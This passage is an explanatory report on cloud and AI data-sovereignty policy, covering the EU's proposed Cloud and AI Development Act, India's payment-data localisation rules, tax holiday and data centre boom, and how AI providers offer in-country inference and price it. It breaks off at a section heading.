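- it has highly sustainable or innovative features;
- it helps to keep the electricity grid stable;
- it uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU;
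- it relieves a serious local shortage of computing power and helps the local economy.

Neither these criteria nor the zones require a European owner, so a Google data center with large batteries and a new cooling system could qualify. The Act creates no large new fund and relies on existing and planned EU programs alongside private investment. Since the hyperscalers have the most money to spend, they could own much of the added capacity, and the Act could reach its capacity target without increasing European providers' share of the market.

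Smaller provisions are meant to help European suppliers and public users more directly. Governments could share idle public computers through a "EuroCloud Federation", which private companies could not join. The Commission could buy cloud and AI services on behalf of public bodies across the EU to get better terms. If at least three member states pool computing time for an advanced European AI model, the EU would match their contribution, as far as its own supercomputers have spare capacity.

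### The charge of discrimination

The first reactions in June were mixed, according to Euronews's *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (2026). By November, according to Marcelin, several groups in the EU supported the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, called it discriminatory. The US government has told its diplomats to defend American law against the concerns behind the proposal. The CCIA, a technology trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, called for "expanding capacity, preserving choice" in the subtitle of *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (2026).

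The objection has some force, because an American company could protect data better than any European competitor and still never reach level 4. It could reach level 3 only if American law changed.

Supporters can answer that most public contracts would stay open to foreign companies. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the approach as based on risk and purchasing rules instead of exclusion. Ownership also affects the risk, because it helps determine which government can give the provider orders. The Commission justifies the remaining restrictions under an exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement that lets members limit access to public contracts when necessary to protect public order.

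That defense should work well for police databases and ambulance dispatch, where a state has identified an activity and assessed the risks. It is weaker for the Act as a whole, because the exception does not protect disguised trade restrictions and the Commission has openly said that it wants European providers to have a larger market share by 2035. The Commission also expects private companies in regulated industries to copy the public sector's requirements. A lawyer for the other side would certainly quote both passages. The added-value points are the most vulnerable to challenge, since they reward European technology without any assessment of risk, though their small weight gives opponents less reason to challenge them.

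### The charge that too little would change

European critics make almost the opposite complaint. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, Warso and Irion (2026) conclude that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build European alternatives. They estimate that about 70% of public sector activities would stay at level 1, because only those that help preserve public order get a fuller assessment. American hyperscalers could serve that 70% much as they do now, and perhaps part of level 2.

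Warso and Irion also fear that the levels would act as a ceiling. The Commission calls level 1 a minimum, but under the article, bodies outside the public-order group "shall use" level 1 services. A city library that wanted a level 3 provider might therefore face a legal challenge from a losing bidder. Warso and Irion recommend that the law expressly allow these bodies to choose a higher level.

They also find a gap in the protection against AI training. From level 2 upward, no foreign-operated AI system may learn from data "generated by using" the service. This plainly covers usage records, but it does not expressly cover a patient's letter that a hospital uploads. Privacy law would still limit what a provider could do with the letter, but the missing words would be easy to add and there seems to be no good reason to leave them out.

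The Commission replies that the requirements should be proportionate and that most public services do not need the highest levels. It is right that a foreign court order for a town's swimming timetable would harm nobody. Also, companies with 15% of the market could not take over most of the public sector's computing within a year or two, and forcing the change too early would probably lead to a long list of exceptions.

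The critics still have the stronger argument about market share. If 70% of activities need only a European location, which the hyperscalers already offer, the Act gives public bodies little reason to change supplier. The Commission says that the special versions hyperscalers sell to worried Europeans "do not address the core sovereignty issues", yet it leaves room at level 2 for a version that satisfies an auditor. The Act could change a good deal for the most sensitive activities, provided that governments assign levels 3 and 4 to more than a handful of them.

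### The risk of uneven application

Inside Global Tech warns that member states may apply different levels to the same activity. France, which already has SecNumCloud, might put hospital records at level 3, while a country that depends on American investment might choose level 2. A company selling an AI service to hospitals in both countries would then need two versions. Covington's lawyers also expect some public bodies to delay moving to the cloud until their governments have finished the assessments.

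To address this, the Commission would write the method and templates for the assessments, and governments would have to report their results within three months and note any departures from the method. If the Commission found a level inappropriate, it could set another one. Recognition of a service would also apply across the EU, so a service recognized in Germany would count at the same level in France. The authority in the provider's home country would decide first, authorities elsewhere would have 60 days to object, and the Commission would settle any remaining disputes.

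These powers could produce reasonably even results if the Commission used them, but they also concentrate political pressure on it. A foreign government that wanted a lower level for hospitals, or "associated" status for itself, would know to lobby the Commission. Warso and Irion would prefer an independent board of national authorities to oversee consistency. For associated countries, they want a public consultation and a published assessment of each condition. The consultation and assessment seem easier to adopt than the board, and they would make a quiet political exemption harder to defend.

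### Where Parliament and the Council stand

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve the Act, and they have not agreed on a text. The Parliament's research service still listed it as legislation in progress on November 18, 2026.

The Council and Parliament have both supported the general aim. In December 2025 the Council asked the Commission to include common criteria for sovereign cloud services in the Act, and Parliament has also called for more digital sovereignty. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on November 11 that members were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers. The two institutions may still disagree about the levels. National governments also wanted a common cloud certificate, but then disagreed over ownership. Covington's lawyers expect the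 levels to be among the main points of dispute when the Council and Parliament negotiate the final text.

The proposal also met difficulties inside the Commission. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the Commission's analysis before it proposes a law, and *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) was the board's third opinion on the file. The opinion was positive, but the board asked for further improvements less than four weeks before publication.

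The Commission plans for a start-up period from 2028 to 2030. If the Act entered into force at the end of 2027, France would have until the end of 2028 to assess its hospitals, and an authority that had to change provider could take until the end of 2029.

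## India: payment data rules, tax breaks and a data center boom

India has no general law that makes companies store or process data in the country. But its banking, insurance and telecom regulators have their own location rules, so running AI in India is often simplest for those industries. Since February 2026 the government has also offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday of about 20 years for using Indian data centers. The tax holiday rewards them for serving customers abroad, so it has little to do with keeping Indians' data in the country.

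### The Reserve Bank's payment data order

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave payment companies six months to start storing all their payment data only in India. It wanted its supervisors to have "unfettered" access to the data, as Scroll.in's *Payments can be processed abroad but data should be stored in India* reports. The order applies to every bank in India, card networks such as Visa, and the contractors that handle payments for them.

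The American card networks offered to keep a copy of their payment data in India if they could continue storing it abroad too. The Reserve Bank refused, and in July 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new customers in India. The ban lasted until June 2022. The networks eventually spent millions on Indian storage because the market was growing too fast to leave, according to *India’s data fortress is a maze of conflicts* in The Daily Brief, a newsletter from the stockbroker Zerodha.

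The original order did not mention processing abroad. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* addressed it in June 2019. A company may process a payment abroad, but it must delete the foreign copy and bring the data back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. If a company processes a payment on Friday evening, the deadline is Saturday evening. If one side of the payment is abroad, the company may also keep a copy of the Indian side's data there.

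The order covers more than a privacy law would. It applies to names, phone numbers, account details and PINs, but also to the amount, time and reference number of each payment, so a bank that removes customers' names must still comply.

### The 2023 data protection act

India's privacy law is much looser. A 2018 draft would have required companies to keep at least one copy of all personal data in India, but the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 dropped that requirement. SFLC.in's *DPDP Rules, 2025* explains that section 16 lets companies send personal data to any country the government has not restricted, though stricter laws for particular sectors still apply. The law firm JSA, quoted in Rediff's *India DPDP Rules*, considers this far more flexible than the GDPR.

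The transfer provisions take effect in May 2027, along with rules that the government issued in November 2025. Rule 15, reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *Rule 15*, lets the government set requirements for making personal data available to a foreign state or a body under its control, but does not specify them. If a US court ordered an American company that runs an AI service to hand over an Indian customer's chats, the company might first have to meet Indian requirements, and could then face the same conflict of laws as in Europe.

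Another rule comes closer to localization. The government can designate organizations that handle large or sensitive sets of personal data as "significant data fiduciaries". On expert advice, it can then bar them from sending specified kinds of personal data abroad, along with the traffic data that records how it moves (Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*). It could localize health records this way, for example, without going back to Parliament. A hospital chain choosing an AI service for 2028 cannot know which data will be restricted, so it has a reason to prefer a model that runs in India.

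### What a bank may send to a model abroad

Suppose a bank in Mumbai wants to use an American model that runs in Singapore. The table shows how the rules in force in December 2026 apply to some of the data the bank might send.

| What the bank wants to send | May it go to Singapore? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program code with no customer data | Yes | Neither the payment order nor privacy law covers it |
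| A loan applicant's employment history | Yes, under conditions | It is personal data but not payment data |
| A live payment, for a fraud check | Yes, for 24 hours at most | The check is part of processing the payment |
| A complaint about a payment made two weeks ago | Doubtful | The deadline has passed, and the record belongs only in India |
| A year of payment records, to train a fraud model | No | Training would need a stored copy abroad |
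| The same records without names | No | The order also covers amounts and times |

India's 2011 privacy rules set the conditions for transferring the employment history. Tampi's *Data localisation is not a binary question* explains that the recipient must protect sensitive data to the same standard as the bank, and that the transfer must either be necessary for a contract or have the customer's consent. The Reserve Bank's separate outsourcing rules also require the bank to keep the right to audit its provider.

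OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs can last 30 days by default, so a bank that sent OpenAI the details of a live payment would break the 24-hour limit unless the bank had the controls that keep content out of those logs.

The two-week-old complaint is harder to classify. For refunds and disputes, the Reserve Bank says that companies can access the data "at any time, from India where it is stored". That seems to let an employee in Singapore look up a record on a screen. A model needs the record for only a few seconds, and if the provider deleted it at once, the bank using the model could argue that it stored nothing abroad. But the Reserve Bank wrote its answers before banks used such models, and Mastercard's case shows that it can punish a company for reading its order too loosely.

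The bank can avoid the argument by running the model in India. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are now available through Amazon's data centers in Mumbai and Hyderabad, and Business Standard's *From data localisation to AI localisation* (2026) lists regulatory compliance first among the reasons companies care where inference runs. Processing abroad is legal for some uses and uncertain for others, and few compliance officers will defend it when a local option exists. As a result, India's storage rule has brought some AI processing into the country, even though it expressly allows processing abroad.

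### Stricter rules for telecoms and government

Some newer Indian measures and proposals are stricter about location than the payment order, and a few are also about who runs the machines.

In July 2026 the telecommunications department told companies that operate communications infrastructure, from phone towers to satellite gateways, to store all their data in India and make no copy available abroad. Under that wording, a phone company could not send its network logs, even for a few seconds, to a model in Singapore to find a fault. Insurers have had to keep their core records in India since 2015.

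In April 2026 the government was considering making energy, telecom and banking companies use cloud systems made in India, according to Vision IAS's *Centre keen firms in critical sectors use ‘Made in India’ cloud systems* (2026), a news summary for civil service candidates. StartupTalky's *Indian Government Considers Sovereign Cloud Mandate for Critical Sectors* traces the urgency to July 2025, when Microsoft suspended the oil refiner Nayara's accounts. Under such a rule, the Mumbai bank might have to stop using Amazon's cloud, depending on what counts as made in India, even though its data never left the country.

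The government has also been reconsidering where it keeps its own data. In September it consulted Google, Amazon and Apple about a sovereign cloud (Cobrapost's *India Works On "Sovereign Cloud", Consults Tech Giants Amazon, Google, Apple* (2026)). A month later, Madhyamam's *ഡാറ്റാ പ്രൊട്ടക്ഷൻ ആക്ട്* (2026), a report in Malayalam, described a decision to bring government data fully under Indian control and move away from foreign servers and clouds.

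The definition of "Indian control" could affect which existing arrangements are allowed. Bhashini, the government's translation service, runs entirely on the cloud and GPUs of the Indian company Yotta, according to an announcement on the government's Digital India site. Yotta is also working with Amazon to put Amazon's equipment inside government data centers, so that ministries could use Amazon's cloud and generative AI on data that isn't allowed to leave those buildings (Amazon's *AWS and Yotta Data Services collaborate to deploy hybrid cloud infrastructure* (2026)). Both arrangements would be allowed if the rule only required computers to be in India, but Amazon's could be excluded if the technology also had to be Indian.

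Indian companies are pushing for wider rules. Rahul Vatts, a director of the telecom company Airtel, argued in September that data residency should not be confused with sovereignty and asked why health, energy and identity data did not get the same protection as critical government data (Business Standard's *Airtel seeks sovereign stack to control Indians' data processed overseas* (2026)). Airtel sells a sovereign cloud and is building data centers, so the rules he wants would bring it customers.

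Ojha (2026), in *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!*, reported in July that a separate AI law under discussion could include a risk framework for companies starting new AI services in India. The proposal mainly concerns risk and liability, not where the models run. The IT ministry has since delayed a consultation paper that its minister had promised by early November, citing developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

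### The tax holiday and the states' concessions

A foreign company that serves customers from machines in India normally risks tax officials finding that it has a taxable presence there. India could then claim a share of the profits it makes from those machines, even if the customers are in Japan. The February 2026 budget proposed to remove this risk until March 2047. Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman offered the exemption to any foreign company that serves customers globally "by using data centre services from India", Outlook Business' *AI Booster* reports.

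The exemption covers 21 tax years, although many accounts round it to 20. Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), the government's explainer, lists the main conditions:

- The government must approve both the foreign company and the data center.
- The foreign company must buy its data center services from an Indian company, which can be its own subsidiary.
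- It must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller.

The Indian data center company and the reseller pay ordinary tax. If the data center company is a subsidiary, tax officials will accept a declared profit equal to 15% of its costs without a detailed audit. A subsidiary that spent $100 million in a year could declare $15 million in profit and owe a little under $4 million, at the usual company rate of about 25%. The foreign parent would owe India no tax on its income from renting those machines to customers in Japan.

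The tax holiday thus favors foreign customers over Indian ones. *India courts Big Tech cloud giants, shields local players with reseller rule* (Patel, 2026) describes it as a reward for routing foreign work through India. A hyperscaler would get no exemption on profits from selling AI to the Mumbai bank through its reseller. For American companies, the US tax on data centers abroad that President Trump threatened in November could cancel much of the benefit.

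Indian states compete for the same projects with concessions of their own. Chavaly (2026), in *Why Aren’t the Data Centres Paying Us?*, lists examples:

- subsidies of 25 to 50% on land
- exemption from stamp duty, a tax on property deals
- full repayment of electricity duty
- a subsidy of ₹1 per unit of power for 20 years
- in Maharashtra, a cut in the required share of green power from 100% to 51%

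A data center that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 million units of electricity a year, so the power subsidy alone, at ₹1 per unit, would be worth ₹876 million a year, or a little under $10 million.

### What companies have promised to build

*Hyperscaler Heaven?*, an October 2026 study by Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group, puts investment commitments over the previous year at more than $300 billion. It projects that the capacity of working data centers will at least triple in three years, and cites more optimistic forecasts of a sixfold increase. An industry estimate quoted by the government in February put existing cloud capacity at about 1,280 megawatts, which would triple to nearly 4,000.

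Google, Microsoft and Amazon account for $80.5 billion, by a count from the broker ICICI Securities in ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026). Among the largest projects are:

- **Visakhapatnam**, on the east coast, where Google is building with the Indian conglomerate Adani. Google announced $15 billion over five years in October 2025.
- **Jamnagar**, in the west, where Jio, the telecom arm of the conglomerate Reliance, plans what should be the country's largest data center by capacity.
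- **Chennai**, in the south, where the engineering company Larsen & Toubro is to install 10,000 Nvidia chips for Together AI, an American company that rents out AI computing.

Airtel wants to expand its data center business from around 125 megawatts to 1,000 within three or four years. Companies have only promised most of the $300 billion, and they can delay or abandon their plans. In February the government counted about $70 billion of investment as under way and another $90 billion as announced.

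Low construction costs help explain the interest. Building a data center costs $6 million to $7 million per megawatt in India, against $10 million to $14 million in the United States (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India’s data-centre allure costs at least a third lower*). On a 100-megawatt site, the saving would be at least $300 million before any tax break. Rhodium ranks Mumbai as the world's second-cheapest major data center hub to build in, after Shanghai.

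### Who the new data centers are for

Tiwari and Goujon find that India's existing computing capacity is "severely underutilized at home", even at subsidized prices. They conclude that the new data centers will mainly extend global cloud networks and serve customers abroad. They also warn that Chinese AI developers, who are short of chips, may want to rent the spare capacity while gaps in US export controls still allow remote use.

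Developers and their advisers describe a different market. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India’s Data Center Boom Shifts Into a Capital-Intensive Phase* reports that scarce power and land limit their plans more than doubts about demand do. The two accounts may rest on different measures. If a cloud company rents a whole building for ten years and leaves many of its chips idle, the owner can still count the building as full. Makhana Mornings' *India’s data-centre boom needs a clearer capacity count* (2026) makes the general point that neither powered halls nor customer commitments show how busy the servers are. Long contracts also do not show where the final users live, so strong demand for buildings is compatible with Rhodium's forecast.

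If Rhodium is right about the customers, residency rules can explain only a small part of the boom. The tax holiday suggests the same, since the government probably wouldn't exempt foreign sales if Indian demand were enough to fill the data centers. The Reserve Bank's order also keeps only a tiny amount of data in India by AI standards. UPI, the country's instant payment system, handles more than 20 billion payments a month. Even at 10 kilobytes per payment, a month of records would total about 200 terabytes, which fits in a single rack of storage servers, while a large AI data center has thousands of racks.

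Running models on regulated data takes far more computing than storing it, so residency rules could matter more as banks and insurers adopt AI. The rules probably help explain why AI companies offer processing in Mumbai and Hyderabad, but they do not explain plans for a gigawatt of data center capacity in Visakhapatnam.

The industry gives residency rules more credit for this growth. Systemiq's *Scaling India’s Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026), which is based on interviews with people in the sector, lists localization requirements among the main drivers of expansion, along with demand for cloud services and AI. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) argues that India produces about a fifth of the world's data but hosts only 2 to 3% of data center capacity, and so depends heavily on hosting abroad. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of the data is probably video and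 messages, which need little computing per gigabyte, and a country's share of data does not show how many AI chips its companies would pay for.

*India emerges data centre hub*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives residency rules a more plausible role. It describes Google's and Microsoft's investments as part of a shift toward large markets where their infrastructure can comply with local regulation. A company that builds a data center in India for foreign customers could also use it to serve Indian banks if the rules tighten. On that view, residency rules would help India compete with other cheap locations, even if foreign customers paid for most of the machines.

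The government presents the tax holiday as a way to make India a global hub for cloud and AI. Domestic sales are still taxed, so the finance ministry's policy is aimed at foreign customers, and the government does not claim that Indian demand will fill the new data centers. India can export computing and still require bank records to stay at home. But if the government wants Indian companies to use more AI, it needs other policies as well. Takshashila Institution's *Building India's Data Centres* (2025) recommends partnerships with other countries to increase demand, not just adding capacity.

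New data centers may be partly a reason for India's residency rules, as well as a result of them. Rhodium describes the country's localization measures as designed partly to raise domestic demand, and the lobbying over India's 2023 privacy law supports this. Jio, Airtel and the payments company Paytm wanted personal data to stay in India unless the government had approved the destination. Online retailers and software startups wanted it to flow anywhere the government had not forbidden, and the Act followed their approach. The companies with data centers to fill lost that argument, but the telecom rules and the proposed cloud mandate would give them much of what they wanted in particular industries.

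### Land, water, power and jobs

An Indian state can give away land and electricity for a data center whose customers are mostly in other countries. Chavaly, a former civil servant, argues that local communities get too little in return. Her main example is the Google and Adani project at Visakhapatnam, 860 meters from a wildlife sanctuary where leopards and pangolins live. She fears ecological damage and water shortages there. Environmental activists have gone to court.

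The two sides also disagree about jobs. Official documents for the project list 2,415 jobs, of which 1,725 would be permanent. Chavaly counters with an industry estimate that a hyperscale data center may need only 30 to 60 permanent staff on site. Some of the gap may arise because a large campus can hold several data centers and the official count may include suppliers' employees. Even the official figure is small for a project of this size in a state that needs work for millions of people.

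Power is a problem for both developers and their neighbors. India has built solar farms quickly, but in the second quarter of 2026 it wasted 11% of its solar generation because the grid could not carry it, according to Rhodium. Data centers also run at night, so they will need other sources of power, which will probably be more expensive. In *Fine Print of a Boom*, Pillai expects resistance to grow when people who live with hours of power cuts see how much electricity the new sites use. ICICI Securities lists power connection delays as a risk for investors and projects that data centers' water use will more than double by 2030.

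National environmental law gives opponents of data centers limited help. In August 2026 the government told Parliament that AI data centers do not need environmental clearance under the main impact assessment rules simply for being data centers (Business Standard's *AI data centres don't need standalone environmental clearance, says govt* (2026)). Large buildings can still need clearance as construction projects, but that review has no separate category for a data center's constant demand for power.

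Rhodium therefore expects the states to be the most likely to change their terms. They promised jobs that the industry cannot supply, and their budgets are already strained. The federal tax holiday looks safer. In a framework published in October, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, asked states to plan for sustainability when they evaluate data centers (Hindustan Times' *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to ensure sustainability* (2026)). It also recommended a single digital system for approvals. Developers can need 30 to 40 approvals for one project, so they will probably welcome the digital system more than the sustainability checks.

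## How AI companies keep processing in one country

Since November 2026 the Mumbai bank has been able to send an old payment complaint to an OpenAI model that runs in India, so it no longer has to guess whether the Reserve Bank would accept a few seconds of processing in Singapore. To offer this, OpenAI has to keep copies of the model on machines in India and stop its software from routing the bank's requests elsewhere. The contract specifies which parts of the bank's work OpenAI must process in India.

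### OpenAI's India service

According to OpenAI's *Versionshinweise* (2026), the German edition of its release notes, the service became generally available on November 10 in India, Japan and Australia. It is for developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API). It covers one model, GPT-6 Luna, and two interfaces, Responses and Chat Completions, which accept text and images and return text. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes the previous generation's Luna as a model for efficient, high-volume work, alongside the mid-range Terra and the most capable model, Sol.

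The service does not cover ChatGPT. If a bank employee pastes a complaint into ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI can store the conversation in India but does not promise to run the model there. It promises to run ChatGPT's models in a chosen region only if that region is the United States, Europe or the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

OpenAI's head of enterprise for India, Nitin Bawankule, said some Indian businesses had not fully adopted AI for important work because they needed the processing done in India. Business Standard's *OpenAI to process AI requests in India to meet data localisation needs* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers this especially relevant to financial companies.

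By then, OpenAI had offered storage in India for about a year. An update to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) added India to the company's storage regions in October 2025. But as with the Melbourne hospital's letter, local storage did not rule out processing abroad. Where a region offers storage without local processing, OpenAI reserves the right to process customers' content elsewhere and keep it there temporarily. Its documentation also warns that the availability of a newer interface, Decisions, in a region "does not imply that inference is performed in that region". A buyer who needs local processing has to check that the offer mentions processing as well as storage.

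### The retention conditions

To get local processing in India, the bank needs OpenAI's approval for "zero data retention", which keeps prompts and answers out of OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs. On Responses and Chat Completions, OpenAI also ignores any instruction from the customer's software to save the exchange. A milder control, "modified abuse monitoring", keeps nearly all content out of the logs but still lets the software save exchanges through Responses. Modified monitoring is enough for storage in India but not for processing there, according to Makhana Mornings' *OpenAI's India inference option changes one part of the enterprise AI decision* (2026). The article comes from a small business site that used an OpenAI system to help write it, so a buyer should confirm its details with OpenAI, though it agrees with OpenAI's release notes that zero retention is required.

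The bank also has to sign a contract amendment on data retention, and it becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI sees less of what the bank's staff do with the model, so the bank has to monitor them more closely.

OpenAI's documentation lists stored conversations, uploaded file libraries, batch jobs and fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own examples) as ineligible for zero retention. OpenAI may still save content from these features when zero retention is on. The bank cannot use them with local processing in India, which covers only Responses and Chat Completions. Without stored conversations, the bank's software has to resend the earlier exchange when an employee asks a follow-up question about a complaint. Because OpenAI stores so little, its promise to store content in India has little effect. OpenAI may require zero retention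 because, without logs, it does not need a separate Indian system for storing and reviewing them.

OpenAI's zero retention has exceptions. For up to 24 hours, OpenAI may keep an encrypted intermediate form of a long prompt on the machine that ran the model, to avoid repeating work. It scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for a person to review. It can also withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model to investigate or prevent severe misuse, if it gives written notice.

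The table shows what the promise covers when the bank uses Luna to summarize complaints.

| Part of the bank's work | Does OpenAI promise to keep it in India? |
|---|---|
| Luna reads a complaint and writes a summary | Yes |
| Web search and other tools that OpenAI hosts | Not available with local processing, according to Makhana Mornings |
| A service from another company that the bank connects | No; that company's terms apply |
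| Billing, account records and usage statistics | No |
| The template that tells Luna which fields to fill in | No |
| The bank's own database and logs | No; the bank decides where they are |

OpenAI treats the template as system data, which may leave the country, so the bank should not put a customer's name or account number in it.

Outside tools cause the same difficulty with other providers. Anthropic lets large American customers restrict Claude to machines in the United States. Its *Enable US-only inference for your organization* explains that if Claude works with Slack or Google Drive, those services still process the data on their own machines, which may be abroad.

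### From the address to the machine

The bank's software sends each request to an address that OpenAI reserves for India. The request travels encrypted, and the first machine to decrypt it can read the complaint, so that machine's location matters as much as the model's. For its American and European addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to keep decryption inside the region. For India, OpenAI promises in its release notes to both process the request and run the model in the country.

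A computer must have a copy of the model before it can answer requests. Sending the model's file to India is fairly easy, but keeping enough accelerators there to run it is expensive, and every extra site is another place where someone could steal the file.

Amazon's Bedrock service rents out models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on Amazon's cloud, AWS. On August 18, 2026, it began processing requests to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, entirely within India, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). Anthropic's Claude had first reached Indian customers through worldwide routing, which AWS's *Access Anthropic Claude models in India on Amazon Bedrock with Global cross-Region* describes. Anthropic later announced processing in India, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More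 Accessible*. By October, Claude requests could stay between Mumbai and Hyderabad, Business Standard reported.

AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* sets out how a request travels:

1. The bank sends the complaint to Bedrock in Mumbai or Hyderabad and names the India version of the model.
2. Bedrock checks which of the two cities has free capacity and, if necessary, sends the encrypted complaint to the other one.
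3. The model runs there and Bedrock returns the summary.
4. Bedrock records the request and the charge in the city where the bank sent it, whichever city did the work.

Both cities have to be open to the bank's requests. If the bank's security team has blocked Hyderabad because the bank has no other business there, requests can fail even though Mumbai is open.

Bedrock keeps the complaint in India if the model's name starts with the India prefix, but may send it to any supported Amazon region in the world if the name starts with the global prefix. A programmer who types the wrong prefix probably wouldn't notice, because the answers look the same. The bank can prevent this by giving its software permission to use only the India version. Anthropic's own API has a similar safeguard, a list of permitted locations, and returns an error if a request specifies any other.

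Bedrock's abuse monitoring differs from OpenAI's. By default, it does not store prompts or answers, but for GPT-5.6 it keeps content that its automatic classifiers flag. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores this content in the region that processed the request and does not share it with the model's developer. Amazon would therefore keep a flagged complaint in Mumbai or Hyderabad.

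### What the other services offer

Anthropic offers less choice when it sells Claude directly. Customers using Anthropic's own API can ask for processing in the United States or accept it anywhere, and Anthropic stores their data only in the United States, according to its *Data residency*. An Indian bank that wants Claude to run in India has to use it through a cloud company.

Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists regional versions of Claude on both Amazon's and Google's clouds for Europe, the United States and the Asia-Pacific, but only on Amazon's for Canada. For Microsoft's Foundry, it lists only the United States, with Europe "coming soon". Further down the same page, however, Anthropic tells European customers that they can choose a country-specific deployment on all three clouds. Given this inconsistency, a European buyer who prefers Microsoft should get written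 confirmation that such a deployment is available.

Microsoft's main promise of in-country processing covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and its other office programs. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that customers in Australia, Britain, India and Japan could have Copilot requests processed in their own country by the end of that year. It planned to add eleven more countries in 2026, including Canada, Germany, Malaysia and the UAE. That would bring local processing to 15 countries, compared with the 27 where Microsoft already offered Copilot customers local storage.

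Microsoft's promise applies only to models it hosts on Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models, so it would not cover a Claude model that Anthropic runs. The promise also applies only "under normal operations", so Microsoft could still process requests abroad when something goes wrong.

### Busy hours and failures

If every Indian machine is busy, a provider can make the next request wait, refuse it or send it abroad. Bedrock's India setting prevents requests from being sent abroad. When OpenAI's models arrived on Bedrock, Yun, an Amazon employee, wrote on the company's news blog that Bedrock queues requests at busy times instead of rejecting them. But the statistics Bedrock gives customers include a count of refused requests, so the bank should plan for both delays and refusals.

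The bank can sort its work in advance. Indian rules allow program code with no customer data to go abroad, so the bank's software could switch to the global version for that code whenever the servers in India are full. Payment complaints would have to wait until those servers had room.

The loss of a whole site is harder to prepare for, because a country with two sites needs many spare machines. Suppose the Indian load needs 400 machines. If each of the two cities must be able to carry the whole load alone, the provider needs 800. With five sites of 100 machines each, it would need only 500, because losing any one site would still leave 400. A provider with fewer spare machines has to slow down or refuse some requests after a site fails. A worldwide service has many more sites to fall back on, and Anthropic recommends its global option to customers who want the most reliable service.

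### Why separate pools need more machines

Even if nothing breaks, several national pools of machines need more spare capacity in total than one large pool. Demand varies from minute to minute, and if users act independently, one person's burst of requests often coincides with another's lull. These ups and downs cancel out better in a large group.

In a simple model, if demand keeps R machines busy on average, the number needed varies by about √R in either direction. A provider with 2√R spare machines has enough about 98% of the time. The share of machines kept spare falls quickly as the pool grows.

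| Average load, in machines | Spare machines (2√R) | Spare as a share of the load |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

One pool with a load of 10,000 needs 10,200 machines. If the provider divides that load equally among 25 countries, each country has a load of 400 and needs 440 machines, for a total of 11,000, or about 8% more than the single pool. In general, dividing a pool into k equal parts multiplies the number of spare machines by √k. With 25 countries, that number grows fivefold, from 200 to 1,000.

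The model probably underestimates the cost, because people in one country do not act independently. They start work at about the same time, and if a payment system fails in India, thousands of customers complain within the hour. That surge could overwhelm an Indian pool of 440 machines while barely affecting a worldwide pool of 10,200.

Separate national pools also need more machines because they can't share capacity across time zones. For example, three countries eight hours apart might each need 600 machines during an eight-hour working day and 300 the rest of the day. If they share machines, 1,200 are enough, because only one country is at work at a time. With separate pools, each country needs its own 600, for a total of 1,800, or 50% more.

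A provider can recover much of that loss. Even if it promises to keep Indian requests in India, it can still process foreign requests there. At night, its Indian machines could serve American customers who have accepted global routing, or do work that nobody is waiting for, such as overnight analysis of documents. The extra cost of local processing therefore depends on what else the machines can do. If a company already has large data centers in India for foreign customers, it can reserve part of them for Indian requests fairly cheaply. In a small country where it would have to install machines for local customers alone, keeping the same promise costs much more per request.

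### What the companies charge

The usual surcharge for regional processing is 10%. OpenAI charges this for requests sent to its data residency addresses, for eligible models released since March 5, 2026. Anthropic charges 1.1 times its standard price for processing only in the United States, and Mistral's *Regional inference* lists the same multiple for the French company's EU and US services. A bank that spends $20,000 a month on eligible OpenAI models would pay another $2,000 a month for regional processing.

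Amazon sets prices differently. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, a customer whose requests stay within one geography pays the rate of the region where it sends them, with no surcharge for moving them between cities. For some models, however, worldwide routing costs less per token (a word or part of one), so customers who keep their requests within one geography in effect pay extra. OpenAI includes data residency in its ChatGPT Enterprise and Education plans at no additional charge.

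The 10% surcharge is only coincidentally close to the 8% in the example above. If it reflected the cost of dividing the pool, it would vary by country, from small in the United States, where these companies probably have most of their machines, to large in the UAE. But Anthropic charges 10% in the United States, and OpenAI's wording seems to apply the charge even in regions where it only stores data and does not divide its computing. The companies seem to have chosen a round number that customers will accept.

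Ten percent is also small compared with other changes in AI prices. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, 2026. For most customers who need local processing, being unable to use some models is a bigger drawback than the higher price.

### Models that arrive late or not at all

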